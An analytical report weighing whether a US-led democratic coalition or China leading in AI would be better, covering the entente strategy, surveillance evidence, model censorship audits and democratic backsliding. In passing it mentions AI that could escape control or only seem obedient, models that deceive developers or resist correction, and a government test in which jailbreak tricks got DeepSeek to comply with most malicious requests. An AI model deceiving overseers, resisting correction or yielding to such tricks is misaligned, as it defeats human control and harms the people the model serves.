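If all five are true, the world would be better off with the United States and its allies ahead than with China ahead. This conclusion is only comparative, so it would hold even if American power were dangerous, provided that Chinese power would be more dangerous. It also leaves open whether anyone should race, since racing is itself dangerous.

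### The entente strategy

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He compares a lead in superintelligence to the technological lead of the American-led coalition in the Gulf War of 1991. The coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it destroyed the Iraqi army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. He also argues that a dictator with such a lead could replace soldiers and police with robots that always obey, and would no longer have to fear coups or popular revolts.

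He adds that a long lead would make AI safer. A coalition two years ahead, unlike one only two months ahead, could spend six months checking that it can control its systems.

In October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an "entente strategy" for getting such a lead. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use its lead to build superior armed forces, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies permanently kept the upper hand they had at the end of the Cold War. He did not think AI naturally favoured democracy, and worried that it might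 favour autocracy by improving propaganda and surveillance.

*Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) applies the strategy to Beijing. The coalition would offer China the civilian benefits of AI, including medicines, if it stopped its aggression towards neighbours such as Taiwan, Japan and India. The coalition would then use AI to defeat Chinese censorship so that Chinese citizens could build a movement for democracy. The second step undermines the first, because the Chinese Communist Party has little reason to accept even valuable benefits if it expects the coalition to use AI to end its rule.

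Amodei's June 2026 version is easier for other governments to accept. Each member of the coalition would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would start with democracies and later admit any country that met its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. This makes the fourth premise less about elections and more about specific protections, some of which a government could adopt without becoming a democracy.

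### Five reasons to prefer democracies

Supporters of the argument have different reasons for thinking that democracies would use a lead better.

The most common reason is that authoritarian governments violate people's rights and would use AI to do it more thoroughly. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on two possible futures, points out that repression has always depended on people to carry it out. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, one for every 180 or so citizens. At that ratio, China would need almost 8 million. With AI, a government could monitor everyone using far fewer people, and the AI might never refuse an order.

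However, a government can repress its citizens without the world's best AI. Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data to control people in Xinjiang. In Anthropic's better scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China gets comparable models in 2029 or 2030. If a 2028 model could automate repression, the American lead would delay China's use of such a model by a year or two, unless the United States used its lead to prevent that use. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wants a dominant coalition to contain autocracies and limit their abuses of AI. But the coalition would have to force a nuclear-armed state to change how it treated its own citizens. The United States did not manage this with Stalin, even when it had the only atomic bombs.

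Condoleezza Rice, Secretary of State under George W. Bush, argues that open societies find and correct their mistakes. In Stanford Engineering's *The future of emerging technologies*, she says she would rather have AI's mistakes happen in a democracy, where congressional hearings and investigative reporters would expose them. She says China would hide them, as it did with COVID. Funds Society's *Condoleezza Rice Warns That the AI Race Between the United States* reports that she repeated the argument to financial executives in 2026 and added that nobody can predict all the problems AI will create.

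During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and the government took grain from villages that were already starving. Tens of millions of people died. The economist Amartya Sen found no major famine in any independent democracy with a fairly free press.

But exposure can come very late. In 1932, the US Public Health Service began a study in Alabama that left about 400 Black men with syphilis untreated, and it ended the study only after a reporter revealed it in 1972. If an AI system escaped control, there might be no time for a hearing. Reporters also can't investigate a model that a company keeps to itself or a government classifies. Most members of Congress didn't know what the Manhattan Project was for, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. A democracy that raced in secret would give up the openness that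 Rice values. She also uses her argument to support light regulation, but mandatory testing and incident reports help an open society find its mistakes.

Aschenbrenner's own reason is pluralism. He writes that he believes in democracy because "I don't know what the right values are". Two centuries ago, slavery was legal in much of the world and women could vote almost nowhere. People today probably accept something their descendants will find just as shocking, and they are more likely to discover it if critics can speak freely. A ruler who used superintelligence to enforce one doctrine forever would stop people from making such discoveries.

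A permanent victory for democracies could also slow moral progress, because rivals sometimes push them to improve. In 1952, the US Justice Department filed a Supreme Court brief supporting families who were challenging segregated schools, and it argued that racial discrimination was helping Communist propaganda. Authoritarian states can change too. Taiwan was under martial law until 1987 and is now a liberal democracy. China's government could also change, though AI-powered repression could make that much harder.

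Some people expect a democratic winner to show more restraint abroad. Aschenbrenner's model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. Political scientists have also found that democracies very rarely fight one another. But democracies do fight other kinds of states, so countries outside the coalition have the least reason to be reassured by this finding.

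Finally, Americans and their allies may be safer and richer if their own side leads. But the Chinese government has an equally good self-interested reason to want China to win, so this argument can't show that an American victory would be better for the world.

### People without a vote

Elections make leaders answer to voters, but most of the people a dominant AI power would affect could not vote in its elections. The United States, for example, has about 4% of the world's population, so if it led alone, the other 96% would depend on its goodwill.

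Sen's finding covers only independent democracies, which excludes colonies such as British-ruled Bengal, where about 3 million people died in a famine in 1943. Britain had a parliament and a free press, but Bengalis had no vote in British elections, and Winston Churchill's government repeatedly refused to send as much grain as officials in India asked for.

Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, calls Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic". It objects that the armed forces Amodei wants to equip answer to a president who had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another into submission.

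Amodei's safeguards mostly protect democracies' own citizens. He would let democracies use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. He would also ban fully autonomous weapons in American law enforcement, but he accepts that democracies may need them against foreign enemies such as Russia. Ukrainians might welcome that exception, but people in a country that the United States wrongly considered a threat would have no court to appeal to.

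The objection reduces the democratic advantage but doesn't necessarily reverse it. Some voters care about foreigners, as the American protests against the Vietnam War showed, and reporters can publish evidence of abuses abroad. Foreigners would probably have even less influence over an authoritarian superpower, where even citizens can't protest safely.

### Anthropic's two futures and Ding's seven objections

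In the first of Anthropic's futures, American policymakers tighten chip controls and stop Chinese companies from copying American models. By 2028, democracies have a commanding lead and set the rules for AI. In the second, policymakers fail to act, China is nearly level, and authoritarian governments shape the rules. Anthropic expects a continuing contest with no finish line, over the quality of models, their adoption at home, their sale abroad and each country's political stability. It supports talks with China about safety, but thinks they would go best if the United States had a large lead.

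In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist whose work on electricity came up earlier, disputes seven of the paper's assumptions.

The argument assumes that transformative AI is about two years away, so decisions made now will settle the contest. Ding notes that in January 2025 Amodei expected it in 2026 or 2027, and jokes that AGI is always two years away. The joke is a little unfair, because Anthropic wrote that such AI would have arrived by 2028, which is consistent with Amodei's earlier forecast.

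Anthropic also assumes that new capabilities will spread almost immediately, so that a government could use them in the field "in weeks, not years". Ding replies that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also cites three OpenAI engineers who recently built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI output. They also had to reorganise their jobs around managing AI agents, and an army would have much more to reorganise. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, the drawbacks of chip controls matter more, because China would have time to build its own supply chain.

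One reader replied that Ding barely considers the possibility that AI will rapidly improve itself. The answer may also depend on the type of weapon, because cyberweapons, unlike drones, don't need factories.

Third, Ding disputes the assumption that if Chinese models were close to American ones, China would win by putting them to use faster. He cites cloud computing, which Chinese businesses have adopted at half the American rate, and his own research suggesting that China's armed forces share less technology with civilian industry than America's do. Rice, however, lists speed of adoption among China's advantages. Cloud computing is an older technology, so it is only a rough guide to how quickly Chinese companies will adopt AI agents.

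His best objection is that there are more than two possible futures. China could keep pace in AI without spreading authoritarian rule around the world, just as the internet spread without making China, Russia or Iran democratic. There also aren't two separate national systems to choose between, since the American company Perplexity, for example, has offered its subscribers a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5. Anthropic's paper also has no scenario in which the United States wins and then abuses its power, although Amodei had warned of this four months earlier.

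The other three objections are in Ding's footnotes. Anthropic assumes that if a Chinese company had been the first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software flaws by itself, the Chinese government would have had first access to it. Ding partly agrees, because Chinese rules may require companies to report such flaws to the state. But the rules are ambiguous, and he is not convinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders.

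He responds to the assumption that Chinese laboratories depend on large-scale distillation of American models by saying that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations that it had pirated books. Anthropic may be hypocritical, but that has no bearing on whether the laboratories depend on distillation. He also cites a warning that Anthropic's broad language about distillation could hurt American AI developers.

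Lastly, Ding doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer. He quotes a finding by Armstrong and colleagues that extra teams can reduce risk when capability is high, but that finding is about the number of teams, not the size of the lead. In the same model, a longer lead lets the leader take more precautions when teams know one another's capabilities, which supports Anthropic. Ding's stronger point is that chip controls could make China less willing to cooperate on safety. If they did, the controls that produced the lead would weaken one of the benefits Anthropic expects from it.

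### Whether the winner would stay a democracy

Courts and elections restrain a government partly because it needs people to carry out its orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can resign or talk to reporters. If AI did their work, a president could ignore the courts and still have an army. The United States might therefore win the race and then lose the qualities that made it the better guardian of AI.

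Amodei takes this danger seriously. He compares democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second among possible abusers of AI, behind the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies like his own. He points out that the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution. Until recently, nobody could have sorted through the recordings, but with AI the government could use them to work out the loyalties of most citizens.

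Amodei has proposed laws to stop agencies from buying personal data for bulk analysis and to put autonomous weapons under the oversight of courts and legislatures. He also wants anyone facing government action to have access to AI at least as capable as what the government uses against them. But Congress can take several years to act, as he observes, while the entente strategy requires democracies to scale up AI quickly. Governments could easily gain this power before legislators pass the laws meant to contain it.

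Supporters can reply that the risk of dictatorship is still lower if the United States wins than if China does. Even if a victorious United States had only a 70% chance of remaining a democracy, few people would give a victorious Chinese Communist Party as high a chance of introducing free elections. This reply is much weaker against proposals to prevent any one country from dominating, because nobody would then have to trust a winner.

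### Whether political systems would still matter

*The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) calls the entente strategy a "suicide race". In an arms race, Tegmark writes, the winner ends up better off than the loser, but in a suicide race both sides lose massively if either one finishes. Tegmark leads an AI safety group at MIT. He believes that researchers are much closer to building AGI than to controlling it, and that an uncontrolled system would overthrow both the American and Chinese governments, so it would not matter whether a democracy built it first.

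Tegmark is right about the cases in which control fails. But if the chance of losing control is 50% whoever leads, somebody keeps control in the other half of cases, and then the leader's political system matters a great deal. The risk halves the value of a democratic victory without making a Chinese victory better. The ranking of the two could change only if one side were more likely than the other to lose control.

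Political systems might stop mattering even if people kept control of AI. Rulers have often had to share power because they needed people to work, fight and pay taxes. If AI did the work and the fighting, American and Chinese leaders would no longer need their people in this way, and both countries could end up ruled by a few people giving orders to machines. This seems a serious possibility, which makes it more important who those few people are and what rules bind them at the start, because nobody may be able to remove them later.

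### Which country would stop a dangerous AI sooner

One argument is that China would be less likely to lose control of AI. Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's ruling elite, suggested in a podcast interview that the Communist Party would watch closely for any AI that threatened its authority. It could place officials in companies and government agencies to look for signs of trouble. On this view, a superintelligence would be the most dangerous rival the party had ever faced, and the party would want to stop it early to keep power. The obsession with control that people criticize in the party might therefore be a reason to trust it to shut down a dangerous AI.

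China has already slowed AI for other reasons, through measures such as limits on importing American chips and on replacing workers with AI. The American government has usually been more reluctant to interfere with private companies, although it held back two companies' models in the summer of 2026.

The argument depends on the party finding out in time. An official who discovered that an important national project had gone wrong might fear blame and report only a minor fault that engineers had already fixed. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about what turned out to be COVID. After the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, Soviet authorities told the public nothing until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. A worried engineer in China could still tell the party privately, so its leaders may know about a problem even when the public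 doesn't. But false reports can mislead the leaders too, as the famine of the Great Leap Forward shows.

The party's motive for stopping a dangerous AI is also narrower than humanity's. It would want to stop an AI that threatened its rule, but it might welcome a superintelligence that only seemed obedient. Aschenbrenner warns that China could reach superintelligence first if it stole American models and was willing to be less cautious than the United States. Nobody has seen either government face a system that it believed could escape control, so it is hard to be confident about which would stop sooner.

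### Three ethical views

A simple calculation can combine these disagreements. Suppose a future led by democracies is worth 100, a future led by an authoritarian state is worth *V*, and losing control of AI is worth 0. If democracies would keep control with probability *d* and the authoritarian state would do so with probability *a*, a democratic lead has the higher expected value when 100*d* is greater than *aV*. The table uses 80% for *a*.

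| Value of a future led by an authoritarian state (*V*) | Chance of keeping control at which democracies do equally well (*d*) |
|---|---|
| 90 | 72% |
| 60 | 48% |
| 20 | 16% |

People who think the two futures would be almost equally good could therefore favor China just because it might slow down sooner. People who think the authoritarian future would be terrible would favor China only if they believed that democracies were far worse at keeping control of AI.

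On a welfare view, which judges outcomes by how well people's lives go, *V* might be fairly high. AI could make everyone rich and help planners avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward. A government that could not lose power might also see less need to police speech, although entrenched dictatorships have rarely relaxed this way. The larger worry is moral stagnation. If future people, animals or conscious machines needed protection that today's doctrines don't give them, a government that silenced critics might never find out. Much of the welfare case for democracy therefore depends on its being better at moral progress, and someone who doubts that it is could put *V* close to 100.

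On a rights view, constant surveillance and the loss of any say in government are wrongs even if people are comfortable. This makes *V* much lower. If permanent repression is worse than human extinction, *V* is below 0 and a democratic lead is better at any level of risk. But people abroad have rights too, including the right to govern themselves. A coalition that used overwhelming force to dictate how other countries lived would violate the principle that justified its lead. A rights view therefore supports a democratic lead for defence much more easily than one for domination.

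A cosmopolitan view counts everyone's interests equally, wherever they live. *Against Aschenbrenner* criticises *Situational Awareness* for putting a nation's security ahead of humanity's. It draws on Nathan Sears, who blamed the same priority for the failure to eliminate threats to human survival in the twentieth century.

China has about 17% of the world's population, four times the American share, so a cosmopolitan should care a great deal about repression there. But Chinese citizens would gain little from an American lead if their government remained repressive and just had weaker AI. People in Brazil or Nigeria would care whether the leader shared medicines and technology with them and left their governments alone. The coalition Amodei proposes would share its benefits mainly with members and deliberately disadvantage countries that stayed outside.

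## Evidence on how democracies and autocracies build and use AI

The case for a democratic lead depends partly on factual claims about repression, restraint abroad, the future of American democracy, and the safety and values of American AI. Most of the evidence on these claims concerns China and the United States, and none of it comes from a government with superintelligence.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

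The most direct evidence that AI helps an autocracy keep control comes from Chinese police purchases. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They used a database of almost 3 million government contracts to find which security agencies had bought facial recognition, and software registrations to find what 7,837 facial-recognition companies went on to produce.

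Local agencies in China bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a figure typically varies, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Something else, such as economic growth, might have caused both, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from local weather on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in the country. They used weather because it affects whether people protest but gives the police no other reason to buy facial recognition. This method gave a larger effect, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

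Police buy the most facial recognition where unrest is worst, so simply comparing areas that have it with areas that don't can't show whether it suppresses unrest. Beraja and colleagues instead looked at how areas responded to weather that usually brings people onto the streets. In an area with an average amount of police facial recognition, a one-standard-deviation rise in such weather conditions raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. In an area with one standard deviation more of the technology, the same rise increased unrest by about 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less. AI that banks, hospitals and schools had bought made no significant difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect an area being richer or better run.

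Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after they bought the technology, and put more of their new recruits in desk jobs. This is a small, early example of a government needing fewer people to control the rest of the population.

The evidence that facial recognition suppresses unrest is weaker than the evidence that unrest leads to purchases of the technology. The main estimate of its effect on unrest is statistically significant only at the 10% level, although it is significant at the usual 5% level when the analysis accounts for local population. Beraja and colleagues don't think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

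They also found that repression helped the companies that supplied the technology for it. Within two years of winning a first security contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Some were for commercial customers, and the company became three times as likely to start exporting. This is a reason to doubt that autocracy will stifle Chinese AI, at least in technologies that the security services want to buy. But government demand can have the same effect in a democracy. The internet, for example, grew out of American military research.

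### Surveillance that democracies sell and use

Companies in democracies also sell surveillance technology. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals from 2008 to 2021, collected mainly from company announcements and news reports. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. For "smart city" systems, China had 158 deals and Germany was second with 124.

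The next table gives the average number of deals per importing country, for the 100 largest economies.

| Importing countries | From China | From the United States | From all exporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 strong democracies | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.2 |
| 52 weak democracies and autocracies | 2.2 | 0.8 | 8.5 |

Strong democracies made more than twice as many purchases as the other countries, partly because they are richer. But China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a strong democracy, relative to its exports of other advanced technologies. American exports showed no such bias.

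Autocracies and weak democracies bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, and the quality of their elections tended to fall at the same time. Strong democracies that bought it had no such decline. These patterns fit the claim that China is exporting tools of repression, but they don't show that the technology caused the decline, since a ruler who had already decided to crack down might rig an election and order cameras in the same year.

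American companies may be less willing than Chinese ones to announce sales to dictators. Beraja and colleagues checked for this by leaving out American deals, and found that China still differed from the rest of the world. This makes the general result more believable, but it can't be used to estimate how many American sales went unannounced.

Democracies also use these systems on their own people. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) cites an independent report by Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray on facial-recognition trials by London's police. They could confirm only 8 of 42 matches as correct. In 2020, a British court ruled that another force, South Wales Police, had used the technology unlawfully. British police later resumed using it under revised rules. From 2001, the US National Security Agency secretly collected Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden's leaks revealed this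 in 2013, and Congress ended the programme in 2015.

Democratic governments do carry out mass surveillance, but courts, reporters and legislators can make them stop or change it. That took 14 years in the American case. Nobody has repeated the weather test on police in democracies, so it isn't known whether their facial recognition also discourages protest.

### Wars between democracies and wars with everyone else

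Established democracies almost never fight full-scale wars against each other, a finding known as the democratic peace. The political scientist Jack Levy wrote in 1988 that it was the closest thing to an empirical law in the study of international relations. Disputed exceptions, such as the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan, depend on how a researcher defines democracy and war.

The democratic peace is the finding that democracies rarely fight each other. They can still fight as many wars overall as autocracies do. For example, over a century a democracy might fight four wars against autocracies and none against democracies, while an autocracy fights two against democracies and two against other autocracies. Many studies have found that democracies go to war about as often as other states, although some researchers think they are slightly more peaceful.

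The finding also does not cover every use of force. The United States helped overthrow elected governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, but neither operation counts as a war between democracies. The political scientist Alexander Downes found that democracies in long wars with heavy losses have been at least as willing as other states to attack civilians.

Researchers also disagree about what causes peace between democracies. One explanation is that voters and legislatures restrain leaders, and that democracies trust each other to settle disputes peacefully. Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa argued in 1995 that the peace was clear only after 1945, when most democracies were allies against the Soviet Union, and that before 1914 democracies were not significantly less likely to fight each other than other pairs of states were. If they are right, a coalition that used AI to defeat all its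 rivals might also remove one of its members' reasons for staying at peace with each other.

### Whether the United States is still a liberal democracy

The V-Dem Institute, a research group at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, rates almost every country's political system. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classifies the United States as an electoral democracy rather than a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. An electoral democracy has free and fair elections but weaker limits on its leaders than a liberal democracy. The report places China among the least democratic countries in the world.

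More than 4,200 experts answer V-Dem's detailed questions about countries they know, such as whether the legislature investigates the executive. V-Dem combines the answers into a Liberal Democracy Index from 0 to 1. One part of the index covers elections and political freedoms, and the other covers civil liberties, the rule of law, and the limits that courts and legislatures place on the executive. The American score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. In 2025 alone, the United States dropped from 20th to 51st out of 179 countries.

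| Part of the American score | Before | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits imposed by the legislature | 0.86 (2024) | 0.61 |
| Limits imposed by the courts | 0.90 (2024) | 0.84 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 (2023) | 0.73 |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 (2024) | 0.91 |

The largest fall was in Congress's power to limit the president. This is a particular problem for the entente strategy because Congress would have to pass Amodei's proposed safeguards against domestic abuse of AI. The overall score could have fallen further, but V-Dem reassesses most questions about elections only in election years, so the 2025 figure still reflects the 2024 election, which Nord and colleagues consider free and fair. The November 2026 midterms will affect the next rating.

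The White House called the finding "a ridiculous claim made by an irrelevant, blatantly biased organization", according to KUOW's *Trump is dismantling democracy at unprecedented speed, global report finds*. Ratings like V-Dem's have also drawn scholarly criticism. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2023) compared experts' judgments with facts that take little judgment to establish, such as how often governments lose elections. The experts reported a worldwide decline over the previous decade, but the facts showed little sign of one. Little and Meng suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic, or that leaders might be undermining democracy in subtler ways. They could not rule out a real decline that only expert judgment could detect.

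This criticism predates the American downgrade and concerns a worldwide trend, so it doesn't show that V-Dem is wrong about the United States, but it is a reason to check another source. Freedom House, an American organisation that uses a different scale, still rates the country as Free, but its 2026 report lowered the country's score by 3 points to 81 out of 100. Both organisations found a decline, but V-Dem's score fell by 24% in a year and Freedom House's by less than 4%, so the size of the decline is less certain than its direction.

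Countries can recover from democratic decline. According to Nord and colleagues, about 70% of the declines in the current worldwide wave have reversed, usually around the end of the first electoral cycle. A recovery on that schedule would take years in the United States. If AI progress speeds up as much as supporters of the entente strategy expect, the country could gain a decisive lead while checks on its president were still unusually weak.

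### What Chinese and American models refuse to discuss

Chinese law requires AI companies to censor their models, and researchers can see the results. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in 100 separate conversations. The questions covered subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as protests and dissidents, and some that it allows people to discuss.

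When Pan and Xu asked the models questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 3% of the time. DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate 22% of the time, compared with 6 to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology.

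The gap between Chinese and American models was much larger than the gap between Chinese and English questions to the same model, and it was smaller on less sensitive subjects. These results suggest that differences in training text don't fully explain the gap between the models. Pan and Xu therefore think regulation is an important cause, though they note that their comparison can't prove it. Most of the models date from 2023, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products.

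In a later, more precise test, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models requests that differed only in the country named. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign democracy or an invented place. They were also more likely to refuse requests to help people organise than requests to express an opinion, even when the organising was peaceful and supported the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors often tolerated criticism but removed posts that could bring crowds together.

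Some of this censorship remains when people run the model on their own computers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 through the company's own service, which blocked some questions with an error message. People who download the model can avoid this kind of filter. But *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) notes that earlier work traced some of R1's censorship to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. A company in Kenya that runs R1 on its own computers could therefore pass the Chinese government's restrictions on to its customers without knowing it.

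American systems sometimes restrict the same subjects as Chinese systems, but for different reasons. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked several systems from July to September of that year. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged sensitive Chinese topics more often than any other category, usually because it classed them as violent. This would look like political censorship to anyone who counted blocked questions without checking why they were blocked.

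### Political opinions and harmful requests

Research cited by Liu and colleagues found that models from different parts of the world also take different ideological positions, though the pattern is less predictable. In a 2024 study, David Rozado gave 24 models 11 tests of political orientation. Most came out left of centre, and the group included Alibaba's Qwen as well as American systems. Chinese state media also appears in widely used training data, so an American model can absorb some of Beijing's views.

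A model that refuses many political requests may look safer than it is. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will help with influence operations, such as campaigns to spread false claims. Chinese models complied less often than most Western ones. To find out why, the researchers gave 19 models 50 claims that were true but critical of China, such as the fact that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. They found that censorship explained part of the low compliance of two Chinese developers' models. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of the requests about China and 70% of harmless political requests.

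An American government test found Chinese models much less safe on other kinds of harm. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. That gap is too large to dismiss, even though the centre belongs to a government that wants American AI to win and DeepSeek has since released newer models.

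These audits show what companies build into public products. They reveal much less about how a military or intelligence service would set up a model for its own use, because it could train the model to answer questions that the public version refuses.

### Binding rules and testing

China has stricter national rules for releasing a chatbot than the United States, but they mostly govern what the chatbot says. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment, required since 2023, and register its algorithm before launch. Pan and Xu report that 238 services completed this process in 2024. The same rules require AI to uphold "core socialist values", and regulators' audits have focused on answers to politically sensitive questions.

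Official Chinese guidance from February 2024 says a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of test questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer. A model could pass both tests and still deceive its developers or resist correction. Chinese authorities discussed loss of control in a safety framework published in September 2025, but the framework isn't binding.

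The main American arrangement, the White House Accord, more closely addresses the dangers that worry safety researchers, but it is voluntary. Some democratic jurisdictions have binding rules. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including loss of control.

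Safety practices also vary among companies in the same country. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group led by Max Tegmark, graded eight developers on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta and xAI got a D, as did China's DeepSeek and Z.ai, and Alibaba got a D−. The grades depend partly on how much information companies publish, so a Chinese company that tested its models privately would do badly. Even so, they suggest that it also matters which American company is ahead, since a lead for Meta might be no safer than a lead for DeepSeek.

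### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested whether anyone in a democracy can limit how its military uses AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

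In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one of two parallel supply chain risk designations of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

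Some democratic checks worked. A company publicly refused its government's terms, sued the government and won one of the cases. A Chinese company would have had far less chance of doing this. But the government could still penalise a company for requesting limits that included a ban on domestic mass surveillance, an abuse that supporters of a democratic lead say democracies would avoid.

The Pentagon has good reason to worry about software whose maker could change it or object to how soldiers use it. Anthropic is a private company that nobody elected, so its veto isn't a democratic check. In a well-functioning democracy, Congress would decide whether the military could use AI for mass surveillance, and both the Pentagon and its suppliers would have to obey. The dispute arose partly because Congress had left so much of that decision to a contract.

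### The strike on the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, a military targeting system that uses Palantir's AI, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Newsweek reports that US officials blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored, and too much reliance on AI.

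The public doesn't know whether AI proposed the school as a target, whether it had old information about the building, or what the person who approved the strike saw. An old map could have led to the same mistake without AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

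Human approval of a target means little if the reviewer has no time to check it. If ten officers had divided 1,000 targets equally and worked for 24 hours without a break, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. The real number of reviewers isn't public, so this calculation shows only why the speed of targeting matters.

The strike also tests Condoleezza Rice's argument that democracies expose and correct their mistakes. Officials talked to reporters, who published evidence of serious failures. But by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had not released its findings. After an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, the Pentagon published its investigation within seven months and disciplined 16 people. The failures in the Minab case have been partly exposed, but there is no public evidence that they have been corrected.

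### Predicting conduct with far greater power

All this evidence comes from governments whose power was limited. Chinese leaders still need police officers and growing companies, and American presidents still face elections, courts and armed rivals. A decisive lead in AI could weaken many of these limits at once. To predict what either government would do then, it helps to know how much of its past behaviour came from its leaders' values and how much from the limits on their power.

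King Leopold II of Belgium is an unusually clear comparison because he ruled two countries at once under different limits. In Belgium, he had to work with a parliament, and during his reign the country restricted child labour and gave all adult men the vote. In the Congo, which he controlled personally from 1885 to 1908, no parliament could stop him. His agents took hostages and mutilated people to force villages to collect rubber, and historians think millions died. After reporters and campaigners exposed this, the Belgian parliament took over the colony, and the worst abuses declined. But the Congolese still had no vote, and forced labour continued.

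Leopold's case suggests that institutions can matter more than a ruler's character, which supports preferring democracies. But, as in the Bengal famine, those institutions mainly protected the people who had a voice in them. The American record at home is therefore a better guide to how a dominant United States would treat Americans than to how it would treat Iranians or Nigerians.

Even within the United States, the record is a good guide to how the government would use AI only if Congress and the courts keep enough power to stop the president and have time to use it. Congress took 14 years to end the bulk collection of phone records, but a country with a short lead in AI might have to use that lead within months.

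## Other possible winners, and whom the public trusts

A country can't build a dominant AI without companies, officials and engineers, and some of them might end up with more power than the government they were supposed to serve. Several governments might also share control, or stay too evenly matched for any of them to dominate. Arguments about whether the United States or China should win leave out these outcomes.

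| Outcome | Who would hold power | What could check them |
|---|---|---|
| One company leads | Its executives and controlling shareholders | Its government, staff and competitors |
| A small group takes over | A few executives, officials or officers | Anyone else with comparable AI |
| One national project leads | The head of government and the project's managers | Courts, legislators and other states |
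| A coalition of democracies leads | Member governments, probably with the United States in charge | Members that make essential parts of the chip supply |
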